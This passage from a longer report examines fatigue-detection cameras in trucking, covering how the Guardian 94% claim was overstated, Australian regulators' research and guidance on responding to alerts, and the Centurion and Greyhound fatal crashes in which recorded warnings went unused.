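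Human analysts confirmed all 11.6 million risky driving events that Guardian recorded in more than 60,000 vehicles over 12 months, according to a Seeing Machines press release (2024). That is about 22 a minute. If each took 20 seconds, the work would need seven or eight people at any one time, plus more for rejected clips, which the total excludes. A centre run by the South African firm Optix reviews up to two million video events a month, according to FleetWatch's *Driver fatigue*.

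About 450,000 of Guardian's 11.6 million events, or one in 26, were fatigue. The analysts therefore look for closed eyes among events that are mostly of other kinds, such as phone use and glances away from the road. The fatigue events are the urgent ones because somebody may need to stop the truck within minutes.

Fatigue events also appear to be much rarer than in the Australian baseline. The worldwide figure works out at about 0.125 per 1,000 km, a twelfth of the baseline rate. In New Zealand, NZ Trucking's *1600+ fatigue events per month in 2024* (2025) reports about 59 events a day from almost 6,000 Guardian cameras over 408 million km, which works out at roughly 0.05 per 1,000 km.

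These fleets already have alerts, so their low rates may mean that the alerts work. The rates could also look low because the 16 baseline trucks were unusually bad, or because the software or the reviewers' rules have changed since. New baseline periods with the alerts off would help to separate these explanations, but a fleet that trusts its alerts has little reason to switch them off. Whatever the explanation, today's reviewers work at a low base rate, closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left.

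### How 94% of events became 94% of risk

The study's headline figure has changed in meaning as others have repeated it. In its customer summary of the paper, *The importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue*, Seeing Machines gives the 66.2% and 94.4% correctly and explains that the second depended on the employer. But it leaves out the study's limitations and who paid for it, and describes the effect as "proven".

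Seeing Machines claims on its website that Guardian is scientifically proven to cut "fatigue-related events" by more than 94%. Further down the page, it applies the figure to "fatigue-related driving incidents", which many readers would take to mean crashes or near-crashes. The Good Design Awards entry claims a cut of over 94% in "the risk of drowsy driving".

The product has also changed. The study's data come mostly from before 2016, when the company launched Guardian. The website and the awards entry attribute the result to a third-generation device that is also designed to detect drowsiness before a microsleep, which the study did not test. The newer device may well be better, but the 94% was not measured on it.

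The figure later came up in a coroner's court. In March 2025 Peter Thistleton, a truck driver, died in Queensland when his truck left the highway at about 4.45 a.m. and rolled over. The police investigator thought he had probably had a microsleep. The truck had no driver monitoring device, and the investigator proposed making them compulsory in all heavy vehicles.

In support, the investigator cited a 2017 study as showing a 66% reduction in fatigue-related incidents, and a 94% reduction when the driver received real-time alerts in the cab. But the 94% reduction also required reviewers and calls to the company, and the 66% figure is the one that applies to an alarm working alone. The investigator also described the device as transmitting data "without human involvement", which leaves out the people who made those calls.

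In *Non-inquest findings into the death of Peter Raymond Thistleton*, the coroner, Lee (2025), accepted the investigator's findings and attributed the crash to fatigue, speeding, drug driving and failure to wear a seat belt. She noted the investigator's proposals, trusted that the regulators would consider them carefully, and sent the regulators a copy, but did not recommend compulsory devices herself. She held no inquest, so no expert testified about where the percentages came from.

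The investigator believed that a Guardian would have alerted the driver and potentially saved him. It might have, especially if he had closed his eyes earlier in the trip. But an eye closure must last 1.5 seconds to count, and a truck at 100 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time. His truck drifted off the road at a slight bend.

The driver's circumstances also give reasons for doubt. He knew he had trouble with fatigue and had moved to more daylight driving because of it. He had a machine for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, but refused to use it. He had also fastened the seat belt behind him, which stopped the truck's sensor from warning that he was not wearing it, so he might not have obeyed a drowsiness alarm either. A call to his employer might have done more than a vibrating seat, if somebody there was ready to take him off the road.

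Earlier, a coroner in the Australian Capital Territory visited Seeing Machines' headquarters while examining a different truck crash. According to The Canberra Times, she then recommended that the territory's government consider incentives for trucking operators to adopt automatic braking and fatigue detection sooner. A demonstration at the maker's office is useful, but it cannot show how often the device is wrong on the road.

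### What a government review found on cameras

The year before the Thistleton findings, Safe Work Australia, the national body for workplace safety policy, commissioned a review of fatigue research to help prepare a code of practice. La Trobe University's *Rapid review on evidence of managing the risks associated with fatigue* (2024) searched three databases for work published from 2013 to April 2024 and included 70 studies of measures to reduce fatigue. More than half were in healthcare, five were in transport, and only one took place in Australia. None tested a camera that watches drivers.

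The review does not cite the 2017 fleet study, although the study appeared within the period searched. The reviewers do not explain the omission, which may simply reflect their search terms or selection rules. They did not reject the study or grade the quality of the studies they included. The review therefore provides no evidence that driver cameras fail, or support for the 94% figure.

Most of the measures the reviewers examined address rest and working conditions. Lighting helped in 10 of 13 studies, scheduled naps in four of six and changes to shift rosters in five of 12. La Trobe University warns that the range of methods makes firm conclusions difficult. The research it says is still needed includes a framework for evaluating new fatigue detection technologies and sharing the findings.

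Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR), one of the two bodies the coroner sent her findings to, had begun investigating the devices in late 2018. Its *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector* (2020) describes a five-phase trial that aimed to find out whether the technology can correctly identify unsafe driving caused by fatigue or distraction, and how operators use it.

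## What supervisors at twelve Australian operators did after an alert

The Australian freight fleet's records did not show what dispatchers did when the monitoring centre called. For the second phase of the NHVR's trial, Andrew Higginson, a consultant, and Drew Dawson, a professor at Central Queensland University, visited depots to find out. Between June and August 2019 they interviewed 79 people at 12 freight and bus companies, including drivers, schedulers, safety staff and owners. They wrote the NHVR report with Madeline Sprajcer, also of Central Queensland University.

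These companies were probably better than average at handling alerts. The NHVR chose them from a pool of volunteers, and each had at least 20 vehicles, in an industry where most operators have fewer than five trucks. The interviews took place on company premises, and each company could amend the summary of its own interviews. About a third of the companies had at least one driver leave over the technology, and the interviewers presumably heard mostly from people who had stayed.

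Most of the companies were new to the devices. Only three had fitted them widely, and the most experienced of these had used them for about three years. Nearly all used Seeing Machines' Guardian camera, and two were trying a brain-activity headband.

### Four distraction alerts for every fatigue alert

About 80% of the alerts concerned distraction, such as phone use or long glances away from the road, and companies credited most of the safety benefit to changes in those habits. Their almost unanimous support for the devices is therefore weaker evidence about drowsiness than it first appears. The enthusiasm surprised Higginson and colleagues, who thought it was too early for clear evidence that the devices identified tired drivers or reduced crashes.

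Fatigue alerts were few. An operator with about 300 trucks reported five or six alerts a day, counting both kinds, which would include roughly eight fatigue alerts a week. Many small companies would get between one and five a month. At that rate supervisors are unlikely to tire of the calls, but they have little chance to get good at handling them.

### From the first alert to the third

The companies agreed that the driver needed an immediate cab alert. They disagreed about what should happen next.

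| Stage | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| First alert | Most had a supervisor phone the driver, who decided whether to continue. Some required a stop at the next safe place. |
| Before a third alert | Some ordered a break of 15 to 30 minutes. Others let the driver and supervisor agree on a plan. |
| Third alert | No company let the driver continue without a chance to sleep, but the required sleep ranged from a "power nap" to seven hours. |

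At one company, the person on duty went through a checklist and decided whether the driver could continue. About a third of drivers who had an event were advised to pull over. A second event in the same shift meant a compulsory break.

Most supervisors used a less formal method and asked drivers to judge their own fitness. This works poorly when the driver has not noticed how tired he is, which is when the alert matters most. Several companies had drivers who denied falling asleep until they saw the video. The shaking seat and ringing phone are also likely to make a driver feel more alert than he did a minute earlier. In the Pittsburgh simulator study, a similar effect soon faded.

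Higginson and colleagues thought the supervisors' informal decisions were often well informed, while some formal scoring systems ignored what the driver said and would have been hard to defend in court. Supervisors said that having video evidence made it easier to ask a driver to rest when the depot was busy.

No company could give evidence for the 15 to 30 minute break. The companies had chosen it because the Heavy Vehicle National Law, which limits drivers' hours in most of Australia, uses breaks of similar length. Breaks of about that length helped only a little in the overnight track study. A short nap may do more, and many of the companies allowed naps, but a driver can take a 15-minute break without napping.

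Larger operators had managers on duty all night. Some smaller operators passed night alerts to a security firm, whose staff followed a script and knew little about fatigue. Other smaller operators dealt with alerts the next day, when a supervisor could still change the roster but it was too late to prevent a crash on that trip. The interviewers also heard, but could not confirm, that some operators had switched on the cab alerts but chosen not to receive any messages.

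### False alarms were visible and misses were not

Every company with cameras had some false alarms, though none could say how many. Drivers who were unusually tall or short, had certain face shapes, or sat too far back set them off. Problems were worst when the devices were new and with the first generation of Guardian. After adjustments and software updates, people found the remaining false alarms acceptable.

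Drivers gave much of the credit to the monitoring centre's reviewers. Reviewers reportedly passed on doubtful clips instead of rejecting them. That reduces the concern that a vendor's staff might reject too many clips, but it means supervisors get some calls about drivers who were awake.

Higginson and colleagues write in one passage that most participants were "not really aware" of the problem of misses, and in another that everyone was clearly concerned about it. The interview answers fit the first account better. Almost no operator reported a miss, and only one raised the possibility that a driver could have a microsleep with open eyes, which a camera would probably not detect.

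Few managers would have known of a drowsy episode that the detector missed. Suppose a small operator gets two correct fatigue alerts a month from a detector that catches 80% of drowsy episodes. The detector would miss about six episodes a year, and the manager would learn of one only if the driver crashed or reported it.

Drivers and managers judged the devices against the existing rules on working hours, which cannot show whether a particular driver is sleepy on a given night. An imperfect camera is an improvement by that standard. This supports buying a camera, but not assuming that a driver isn't sleepy because the camera has given no alert.

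### An absolute authority to stop

Higginson and colleagues found that every company gave drivers absolute authority to stop. A driver who felt too tired could pull over, whatever the camera showed, and nobody could overrule him. Drivers confirmed this in private as well as in front of managers. The researchers had expected some companies to push drivers to keep going whenever the device gave no alert.

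The rule is a sensible guard against overreliance because it prevents the company from arguing that no alert means no problem. But it protects only drivers who recognise that they are tired and are willing to stop. In the simulator experiment by Williamson and colleagues, people under time pressure rarely stopped even when they were free to. The interviewers did not count how often drivers used their authority to stop, or check whether drivers lost pay or work by doing so.

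Higginson and colleagues therefore proposed that a driver's statement that he is unfit should be final, but that the company could overrule a driver who said he was fit if there had been several alerts or he had clearly slept too little.

Most companies wanted the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator to allow more flexible hours to operators with detection devices, and several suggested exemption from roadside inspections. Granting more flexible hours would risk another kind of overreliance, because a lack of alerts would help justify letting someone drive longer. The evidence was too weak to support this. Few companies had compared products carefully before buying, and only one supplier could provide even basic validation data. Most participants did accept that the devices could not replace the law on hours.

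### What drivers and rosters learned from alerts

Many drivers used alerts to learn their own signs of tiredness, such as rubbing their eyes, scratching their head or jiggling a foot. Some saw an alert as a professional failure because they thought they should have noticed their tiredness before it went off. Managers said drivers were taking earlier and more frequent breaks to avoid alerts.

If so, the alerts did what the US field trial's alarm had failed to do. But nobody measured the breaks, and drivers can also avoid alerts without resting. One operator recorded eight events in its first six months and seven in the next twelve. If the underlying rate had not changed, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven.

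Schedule changes are stronger evidence that alerts affected rest. One company moved a driver's start from 4 a.m. to 6 a.m. after repeated high readings. Others moved drivers to day work or sent them for sleep apnoea tests. Most alerts came in the first few hours of a shift, partly because many shifts began before dawn, when the body is least ready to be awake. Managers had expected fatigue late in the shift.

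Most companies had no method for finding such patterns. Staff with no training in the subject made their own charts, often from a handful of events. Higginson and colleagues recommended a national database because identifying causes reliably would take hundreds or thousands of alerts.

### Why these drivers accepted cameras

These drivers accepted monitoring far more readily than the US mine drivers, few of whom wanted a camera or a headband. How companies used the footage probably explains part of the difference. Guardian saved only a few seconds around each event, and companies limited access to a few senior staff. No driver reported being punished for a fatigue event, although companies disciplined drivers for using phones and dismissed several for covering the camera. Most drivers rejected continuous recording as an invasion of privacy.

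Drivers welcomed a second camera facing the road, because it could show that a crash was not their fault. Other drivers came to support the cameras after seeing footage of colleagues asleep at the wheel. One company had promised a vote on the cameras after 12 months but never held it, because drivers supported the cameras as soon as they saw the videos.

Such footage also explains why silent baselines, or trial periods without alerts, are rare. One operator planned one, but the boss ended it after two weeks of watching the clips. That decision is hard to fault, though it left the company with little to compare later results against.

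The mine drivers answered on anonymous forms, while the Australian drivers talked to visitors at their employer's depot.

### The regulator's guide

In 2019, companies asked for advice on what to do after an alert. The NHVR responded with *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology (FDDT)* (2024), which it wrote with Dawson, Higginson and Sprajcer after 28 more interviews in 2023. The interviews covered 16 transport companies, seven of them from the first round, along with police, regulators and vendors. The document's templates are optional, and companies may adapt them.

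Companies first have to decide how to set the alerts. The NHVR reports in its guide that it would be unusual for a device to wait more than 2.5 seconds before responding to closed eyes, or more than 4 seconds for eyes off the road, or to switch on only above 25 km/h. These limits come from what companies and vendors said, not from an experiment. The guide sets no lower limits, so it doesn't help a company decide when a sensitive setting produces too many false alarms.

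After a fatigue alert, a supervisor phones the driver and rates the risk. One flowchart, adapted from companies' practice, sets the response:

- At low risk, the driver continues and the supervisor monitors him.
- At moderate risk, he takes a 15-minute break.
- At high risk, he takes a 30-minute break with a chance to nap.
- At extreme risk, he stops for at least seven hours.

A second alert leads to at least the 30-minute break, and a third to the seven-hour stop. The driver must also stop whenever he feels unable to continue. Under a stricter template in the same guide, the supervisor tells the driver to pull over and take a break after every fatigue alert.

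The guide also calls for a long break with a night's sleep, and an investigation, after three alerts in seven days spread over at least two shifts. The Cortez mine acted on three alerts too, but counted only those without a break between them. A fleet of 300 drivers with eight alerts a week scattered at random would have a driver reach three in a week only about once in 20 years. Three alerts are therefore a strong sign of a problem with that driver's sleep or roster, or of a camera that misreads the driver's face.

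### One alert at 4 a.m.

A hypothetical driver works five nights a week from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m. He slept for five hours before this shift, until 3 p.m., and for seven hours the day before. That just satisfies the guide's pre-start form, which requires five hours' sleep in the last 24 and 12 in the last 48. At 4 a.m. the camera detects that his eyes are closed, the seat shakes and a supervisor rings.

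The guide offers three forms for rating his risk. The table shows each form's result if he admits that he is sleepy and if he plays it down.

| Form | What it covers | He admits he is sleepy | He plays it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Alertness now and at the alert, hours and quality of sleep | 18 points: 30-minute break | 30 points: 15-minute break |
| Yes or no | Whether he needs to stop, noticed the alert and can continue | Stop | Continue |
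| Roster and sleep | Working pattern, recent sleep and self-rated sleepiness | High risk: 30-minute break | High risk: 30-minute break |

On the points form, the sleepy driver's answers are 5 out of 10 for alertness now, 3 for alertness at the time of the alert, 5 for hours of sleep and 5 for sleep quality. If he answers 9, 8, 5 and 8 instead, he can halve his break without lying about how long he slept.

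A scoring flaw happens to make the form safer. Its four answers can total at most 40, but the low-risk band runs from 40 to 50, so only a driver who claims perfect alertness and ten hours of excellent sleep can continue without a break.

The roster form is the hardest to influence by understating sleepiness because it uses the highest of three scores. This driver's 55-hour week of nights makes fatigue "possible" however alert he claims to be, and the form then combines that rating with the severity of a crash, rated here as "major". If the company rated a crash as "catastrophic", admitting that he was sleepy would raise the risk from high to extreme and stop him driving for seven hours. A driver can therefore still benefit from understating his sleepiness on this form, but less than on the others.

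The supervisor would do best to have the driver park before he answers the questions, using the roster form. This takes longer, but the supervisor can fill in the roster part before ringing.

One of the guide's examples shows why a first conversation may not be enough. After a first alert, a driver said he felt fine, and the supervisor advised him to take a break. After the second, he stopped for 30 minutes and explained that a teething baby was keeping him awake. The company changed his shift times the next day.

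If the invented driver does not answer, the NHVR advises the supervisor to keep calling and texting, and to check on the tracking system whether the truck is moving. The guide does not specify when the supervisor should contact the police or another driver nearby. Companies without a night supervisor get a separate flowchart, in which the driver scores his own risk and chooses his own break, though at 4 a.m. he may be too tired to do either well.

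### False alarms and misses in the guide

If a driver insists at 4 a.m. that an alert was false, the supervisor should assess him anyway. The NHVR points out that the device may be working as set and that tired people often don't notice they are tired. The advice is good for any single alert, but it gives companies no reason to count false alerts, and without a count a manager cannot tell when drivers have good reason to stop believing the device.

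The NHVR considers misses a far greater problem. They happen when a tired driver does not show the signs the device looks for, or when the device has failed and nobody has told the driver. Some devices do not clearly show whether they are working. The guide recommends checking the device before each trip and taking extra precautions if it is broken.

The guide also asks drivers to report times when they were tired and no alert came. These reports are valuable, but drivers have reason to hesitate, because driving while impaired by fatigue is an offence and a report may amount to admitting it. The guide's sample policy also allows a company to use the data in performance evaluations after repeated fatigue or distraction events. A company that wants honest reports would do better to promise not to punish anyone for them.

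### The missing phases of the trial

The NHVR planned to follow the interviews with a field test. Its *Introduction to the Fatigue Monitoring Trial* (2019) set out a third phase to assess the devices in use and check the interview findings, a fourth to consult on including the devices in the law, and a fifth to report, all by June 2020. In June 2022 the law firm Holding Redlich (2022) noted that the regulator had not yet published findings from these phases. The NHVR's *Fatigue Monitoring Trial* page lists only the first two phases, and the 2024 guide does not mention a field test.

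Holding Redlich concluded that the devices had proved effective. The trial's published phases cannot support that, since one was a desk review of products and the other consisted mainly of opinions. The trial has not published findings on whether the devices correctly identify unsafe driving, which was its stated aim. The closest substitute is a comparison of devices by three Australian institutions, which also produced a buyer's guide for fleets, according to the Australian Automobile Association's *Evaluation, validation, and comparison of fatigued driving monitoring technologies*.

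Few fleets have worked out what should happen after an alert, according to Truckinginfo's *Catching Driver Fatigue is One Thing* (2026), an article sponsored by the camera vendor Lytx.

### What Australian law now recognises

In 2019 the law did not recognise detection devices. The amended Heavy Vehicle National Law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, recognises them indirectly at most. According to the NHVR's *Alternative Compliance Accreditation*, operators can apply for non-standard hours if they submit a safety case and a fatigue risk management system. The NHVR considers their "fatigue controls and countermeasures", which could presumably include cameras, but its account of the scheme does not mention detection technology. Whatever device is fitted, a solo driver may not work more than 15.5 hours in 24 and must have at least seven hours of continuous rest.

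In January 2026 the National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) issued its *Master Code of Practice*, which advises companies on managing transport risks. According to Seeing Machines' *What the NHVR 2026 Master Code means for fatigue and distraction*, the code includes detection devices among the controls for fatigue but is not a legislative requirement. An operator can therefore cite official guidance when it installs cameras, but having them does not by itself allow longer hours.

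Drivers now have firmer legal backing to stop. At its *HVNL Industry Information Session* in May 2026, the NHVR explained a new duty not to drive any heavy vehicle over 4.5 tonnes while unfit, whether from fatigue, illness or distress. The NHVR says the duty legally empowers drivers to stop. It also told employers that "a check-box on a pre-start sheet is not enough" to establish fitness, although its own 2024 guide includes such a sheet, the same one the 4 a.m. driver passed.

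When a participant asked whether a company must pay a driver who declares himself unfit, the NHVR replied that this was a matter for sick leave and employment agreements. A driver with no paid leave could lose a night's wages by using his right to stop.

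## Two companies that recorded warnings and did not use them

Most of the Australian companies that the NHVR's researchers visited had someone to handle alerts. Centurion Transport, a freight company in Perth, also had staff on duty day and night to answer drowsiness alerts. But a contractor's driver turned his camera away from his face, and for nearly eight weeks nobody acted on reports that the camera could not see him. He then had a fatal crash. In the United States, Greyhound's cameras recorded 71 risky-driving events in a year by one bus driver, who then had a fatal crash. The company had no policy for using the recordings to improve driving.

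### Why the Centurion camera was facing the wrong way

Centurion tried Guardian, the Seeing Machines camera, in 10 trucks in 2016 and began fitting it across its fleet in February 2017. It also paid for the cameras in its contractors' trucks. One contractor's truck carried a "two-up" team, in which one driver sleeps in a bunk while the other drives. At about 11.30 p.m. on 26 October 2017, the truck left the road 87 km from Newman, in the north of Western Australia, overturned and caught fire. The man in the bunk died. The driver had minor injuries, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years and four months in prison for dangerous driving causing death.

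The prosecutor told the jury that Guardian had alerted the driver 25 times between April and September for closing his eyes. According to The Canberra Times' *WA truckie guilty over fiery fatal crash*, the prosecutor said the driver became fed up with the alerts and turned the camera so it could not capture his face.

The motive comes from the prosecution's account, but the court accepted Seeing Machines' records showing that the driver had moved the camera deliberately on 2 September. The cause of the crash is less certain. Community News' *Court hears truckie fell asleep before fatal crash* reports that the defence argued he had heard a loud bang beforehand and that a tyre could have failed. The judge made no specific finding in sentencing that he had fallen asleep, and the fire destroyed the truck's recordings.

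The 25 alerts were themselves a warning. The camera had been in the truck since about 18 April, so the driver was averaging one every five or six days. The Government of Western Australia's *Prosecution Details*, the official record of the case against Centurion, does not describe how the company responded to them.

### What the daily reports showed

Guardian logs a "field-of-view exception" when it cannot track the driver's eyes or mouth for 10 minutes above a set speed. Between 2 September and the crash it logged 468 of these for the truck, 465 because the camera was misaligned. That is about eight or nine a day, and at least 78 hours of unmonitored driving if the 10-minute periods did not overlap. The other driver shared the cab, so the camera was probably not monitoring him properly either.

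Centurion's settings treated these exceptions as the least urgent kind of event.

| Event | Trigger | Cab alert | How Centurion found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Eyes closed or nearly closed for 1.5 seconds | Sound and seat vibration | Phone call and email within minutes, once a reviewer had confirmed it |
| Distraction | Head turned away from the road for 4 seconds | Sound | Next morning's report |
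| Field-of-view exception | No view of the face for 10 minutes | None | Next morning's report |

The report arrived by email at 6 a.m. and covered only the previous 24 hours. By late October, Centurion was receiving data on about 120 vehicles. A reader could see that a truck had several exceptions the day before, but not that it had been having them for weeks.

The problem was also easier to overlook because the misalignments appeared in the activity report, alongside the drivers' behaviour, rather than in the separate daily email that listed equipment faults. The camera still recorded 10 distraction events in the truck during those weeks, so it may have seemed to be working.

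### Telling an alert driver from a blind camera

Guardian gives no drowsiness alert when it cannot detect the driver's eyes. This avoids the false alarms of the device in the US field trial, which counted missing eyes as closed. But a camera pointing at the door also gives no drowsiness alerts, just like one watching a driver who is wide awake.

The most useful check on whether the system is working is the share of driving time in which the camera could see the driver's eyes. Suppose two trucks each drive 50 hours in a week without a drowsiness alert, but one camera tracked the driver's eyes for 47 hours and the other for three. The lack of alerts is some evidence that the first driver stayed awake, but almost none that the second did. A fleet should report alerts per hour of tracked driving and show the untracked hours beside them.

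Another check is to compare a driver's alerts with his own history. At his earlier rate, the Centurion driver would have set off about ten more alerts between 2 September and the crash. If alerts came at random, the chance of a driver like him having none in that time would be less than 1 in 10,000. Real alerts tend to come in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely, but eight weeks without an alert from such a driver would still be a good reason to inspect the camera.

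Checking the device before each trip, as the NHVR advises, would catch a camera knocked by accident. But the check depends on the driver, and a driver who wants to avoid alerts can move the camera afterwards. A cab alert for a blocked view has the same limitation, because a driver who turned the camera on purpose already knows the view is blocked.

The company therefore needs its own check. The Government of Western Australia lists three ways in which Centurion might have spotted the trend:

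- having the same employee read every daily report
- comparing each report with earlier ones, such as those from the last seven days
- entering the data in a database

Relying on one employee's memory is the weakest of these, since people take holidays and 120 vehicles are hard to remember. A simple database rule, such as flagging any truck with repeated exceptions on three days in a week, would probably have identified this truck within days.

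A manager who read the daily reports properly could have phoned the driver and booked an adjustment in the first week. An instant message to the company would have been faster still, but speed was not the main problem. Only a firm in Perth could adjust the cameras, so nobody could have realigned this one on the road. Instant messages about every lost view might also have included many harmless cases, since vibration can shift a camera too.

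### The charge against Centurion

The state charged Centurion under its workplace safety law with failing to protect its contractor's drivers, as far as was practicable, from the hazard of driving while fatigued. The charge covered only the weeks when the camera was misaligned, and the prosecution did not allege that Centurion caused or contributed to the death. Centurion pleaded guilty in August 2022. That December a magistrate fined it A$40,000 and ordered it to pay A$18,996.30 in costs.

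The prosecution argued that Centurion could have set the system to send an alert when the camera lost the driver's face, and could have taught the staff who monitored the system that these exceptions existed and how to respond to them. According to the official record, the first measure would have meant departing from Seeing Machines' recommended settings, so following those settings did not protect the company.

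Centurion had otherwise taken care with the cameras. It had trained drivers, told them not to interfere with the equipment, and hired an extra person so that somebody could answer drowsiness alerts at night. By the time the official record was written, it had spent more than A$2.5 million on 462 systems. But all this effort went into responding to alerts that arrived. In WorkSafe WA's *Transport company fined $40,000 over fatigue safety system breach*, the state's workplace safety commissioner said that Centurion "put the system in place but then neglected to use it properly".

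Nobody knows whether a working camera would have prevented the crash. The driver had kept working through 25 alerts, and another might not have stopped him. But a manager who discovered that he had disabled the camera would have had a much stronger reason to take him off the road.

### The Greyhound crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not issue fines. Its *Collision of Motorcoach with Combination Vehicles Parked Along Exit Ramp* (2025) describes the crash of a Greyhound bus near Highland, Illinois, at 1.48 a.m. on 12 July 2023. The bus was carrying 20 passengers from Indianapolis to St Louis. It left the motorway on the ramp to a rest area at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit three trucks parked on the shoulder, killing three passengers.

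Passengers said the bus had repeatedly drifted over the rumble strips. One fastened his seat belt about ten minutes before the crash because the driving frightened him. The driver had been awake for about 17 hours. He had a four-and-a-half-hour break in Indianapolis but did not use the hotel that Greyhound provided.

The NTSB concluded that fatigue caused the crash and that Greyhound's irregular schedules contributed to the fatigue. On three consecutive days in June, the driver's shifts had started at about 3 a.m., 4.30 p.m. and 10.30 a.m.

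### None of the 71 events was for drowsiness

Between 2013 and 2015, Greyhound had fitted its buses with Lytx cameras that faced both the driver and the road. The system could warn the driver and save a 20-second clip when he braked hard, sped or followed too closely. It scored each event from 0 to 10 according to settings that Greyhound chose. The table groups the driver's events from July 2022 to July 2023.

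| Type of event | Number | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Following too closely | 25 | 4 to 5 |
| Failing to stop, or to stop fully, at a sign or light | 20 | 3 to 5 |
| Speeding | 13 | 5 to 10 |
| Blocked camera lens | 4 | 0 |
| Using a phone or other device | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Late braking or braking for a red light | 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Collision or unavoidable near-collision | 2 | 0 |
| Lane departure | 1 | 3 |
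| Late departure | 1 | 3 |
| Drowsiness | 0 | |

The zero for drowsiness is poor evidence that the driver had been alert all year. Greyhound told the NTSB that its cameras could detect signs of fatigue such as weaving, but it had no policy for collecting or analysing these signs. The NTSB thought the system might not have been set to respond to fatigue. Lytx could not recover any video of the crash from the damaged unit, so nobody knows whether the driver heard a warning that night.

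Greyhound also gave a blocked lens a score of zero, although it had warned drivers in a memo that blocking the camera could lead to discipline. The NTSB does not establish whether this driver covered his lens on purpose. Either way, four periods in which the camera did not have a clear view would have added nothing to his score.

In May 2023 the driver was among the 20 highest-scoring of Greyhound's 1,054 drivers. The NTSB concluded that Greyhound missed an opportunity to identify him as being at high risk of a crash. Deborah Lockridge, a trade-press editor, went further in an opinion column, arguing that Greyhound "had the tools to see this crash coming" (Lockridge (2025), in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won't Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight*). That goes too far, because tailgating and speeding show that a driver takes risks but don't show that he is about to fall asleep.

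The clearest warning about drowsiness came from an earlier crash, not the camera. In 2018 the same driver had run a bus into the back of a truck in California, and the police report noted that he was fatigued. Greyhound said it had reprimanded him but could not find the letter of reprimand.

### Why nobody acted on the pattern

Greyhound's safety manual, rule book and union contract did not explain how managers should use the camera data for coaching or discipline. The company kept its disciplinary records on paper at individual terminals and lost some when terminals moved. Investigators obtained written records of 13 violations between 2019 and 2021, nine of them for speeding, but the driver's official personnel form had only three entries. Greyhound produced no record of acting on the 71 events.

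The NTSB had found similar faults after a Greyhound crash in San Jose, California, in 2016. It asked the company to create accessible personnel files and a policy on repeated unsafe driving. Greyhound reported progress, and the NTSB closed both recommendations, judging the company's response acceptable. Greyhound was sold in October 2021, which may explain some of the lost records. NTSB board member Thomas Chapman wrote that the company had returned to its earlier flawed approach.

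Ordinary regulation did not reveal the problem either. Federal inspectors had rated Greyhound "satisfactory" about a month before the crash, and the driver was within his legal hours that night.

After the Highland crash, the NTSB recommended that Greyhound start a proper fatigue programme, make schedules more regular, keep electronic personnel files and check whether new safety technology is working as intended. It also asked the company to build camera events into its "safety and disciplinary policies", with limits on how many violations a driver may have and penalties up to dismissal. The recommendation covers fatigue detection as well as violations such as speeding.

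Treating drowsiness alerts like speeding is risky. Unlike speeding, falling asleep is not something a driver can choose to avoid when he has slept badly or worked an erratic roster. If drowsiness alerts count towards dismissal, he has a reason to turn the camera away, as the Centurion driver did merely because the alerts annoyed him. Greyhound could follow the recommendation more safely by disciplining drivers for speeding and tampering, and responding to drowsiness alerts with rest and a review of the roster.

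The NTSB cites research by Hickman and Hanowski (2010) in which cameras combined with coaching cut safety-related events per 10,000 miles by 52.2%. That supports coaching for risky driving generally, but does not show that coaching makes drivers less sleepy.

### An unread equipment report and an unused driving record

Centurion's warning was about the equipment. Acting on it required no judgement about the driver's character or health, and one phone call could have begun to fix the problem. Greyhound's warning was a pattern of behaviour across 71 events, none of which alone required anyone to take the driver off the road. To act on the pattern, the company needed a rule for how many events were too many and who had to respond.

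At both companies, the absence of drowsiness alerts was also weak evidence about the drivers' condition. There is no evidence that managers took it as proof that a driver was fit, but they kept sending drivers out without checking whether anything was measuring drowsiness, which was just as dangerous. A company can rely too much on a detector without thinking about it, by assuming that the hard part was installing it.

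### Liability for unread alerts

Recorded data can help a court establish what a company could have known and when. In the Centurion case, the logs provided the number of exceptions, the dates and proof that reports had reached the company's staff. In a civil claim against a company like Greyhound, lawyers for injured passengers could use a driver's place among the 20 worst as evidence that his employer should have stepped in. Greyhound declined to comment further on the crash because of continuing litigation, according to Insurance Journal's *Shortage of Overnight Truck Parking Blamed for 2023 Fatal Bus Crash* (2025).

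This gives companies an incentive not to collect warnings. A rival of Centurion that had bought no cameras could not have been prosecuted for ignoring their reports, although its drivers might have been just as tired. Fear of sanctions might also explain why some Australian operators chose to receive no messages from their devices, according to an unconfirmed account from NHVR interviewers.

Avoiding data is a poor legal defence, at least under Australia's national heavy vehicle law, which does not apply in Western Australia. In one prosecution that the NHVR describes, the magistrate said that managing directors cannot cover their eyes and ears to escape responsibility and must take positive steps to monitor compliance. Ordinary records can also expose a company to liability. NHVR's *Case learnings* (2023) describes a contracting company that breached its safety duty after eight drivers committed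 193 fatigue-related breaches in about five weeks. The company knew that the drivers were exceeding their hours, but allegedly discussed this only in terms of cost and possible overclaiming.

The NHVR's 2026 code lists cameras among the normal controls for fatigue. As more official guidance does the same, a company without them may also find it harder to argue that it did everything practicable. Centurion's fine was under 2% of what it had spent on the system, and the company could have avoided the charge with a few minutes' reading a day, so the fine alone is a weak reason not to buy cameras. A civil claim after a fatal crash could cost far more, and a small operator with no night staff has more reason to worry about alerts that it cannot answer.

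Regulators could reduce that worry by defining a reasonable response, for example checking camera visibility weekly and following up every verified drowsiness event within a set time. A company that met the standard could then use its records in its defence.

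## Fleet cameras whose alerts are sorted by software

Centurion's staff did not compare one day's report with the next, and Greyhound's managers had no rule for deciding when a driver's events added up to a problem. Software can easily compare reports and apply such a rule, and camera vendors now sell it. In many products launched in 2026, software picks the events a manager sees, and in some it can send a driver feedback before any manager has watched the clip. This lets a fleet handle far more alerts, provided the software discards the right ones.

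### From the cab to the coaching queue

As in the Australian freight fleet, the camera warns the driver and uploads a short clip. Software then scores the event by type and severity and adds it to the driver's record. Depending on the fleet's settings, the event may lead to a phone call or join a coaching queue, a list of clips for a manager to discuss with drivers later.

Because the cab alert comes before the sorting, better sorting spares managers from false alarms but not drivers.

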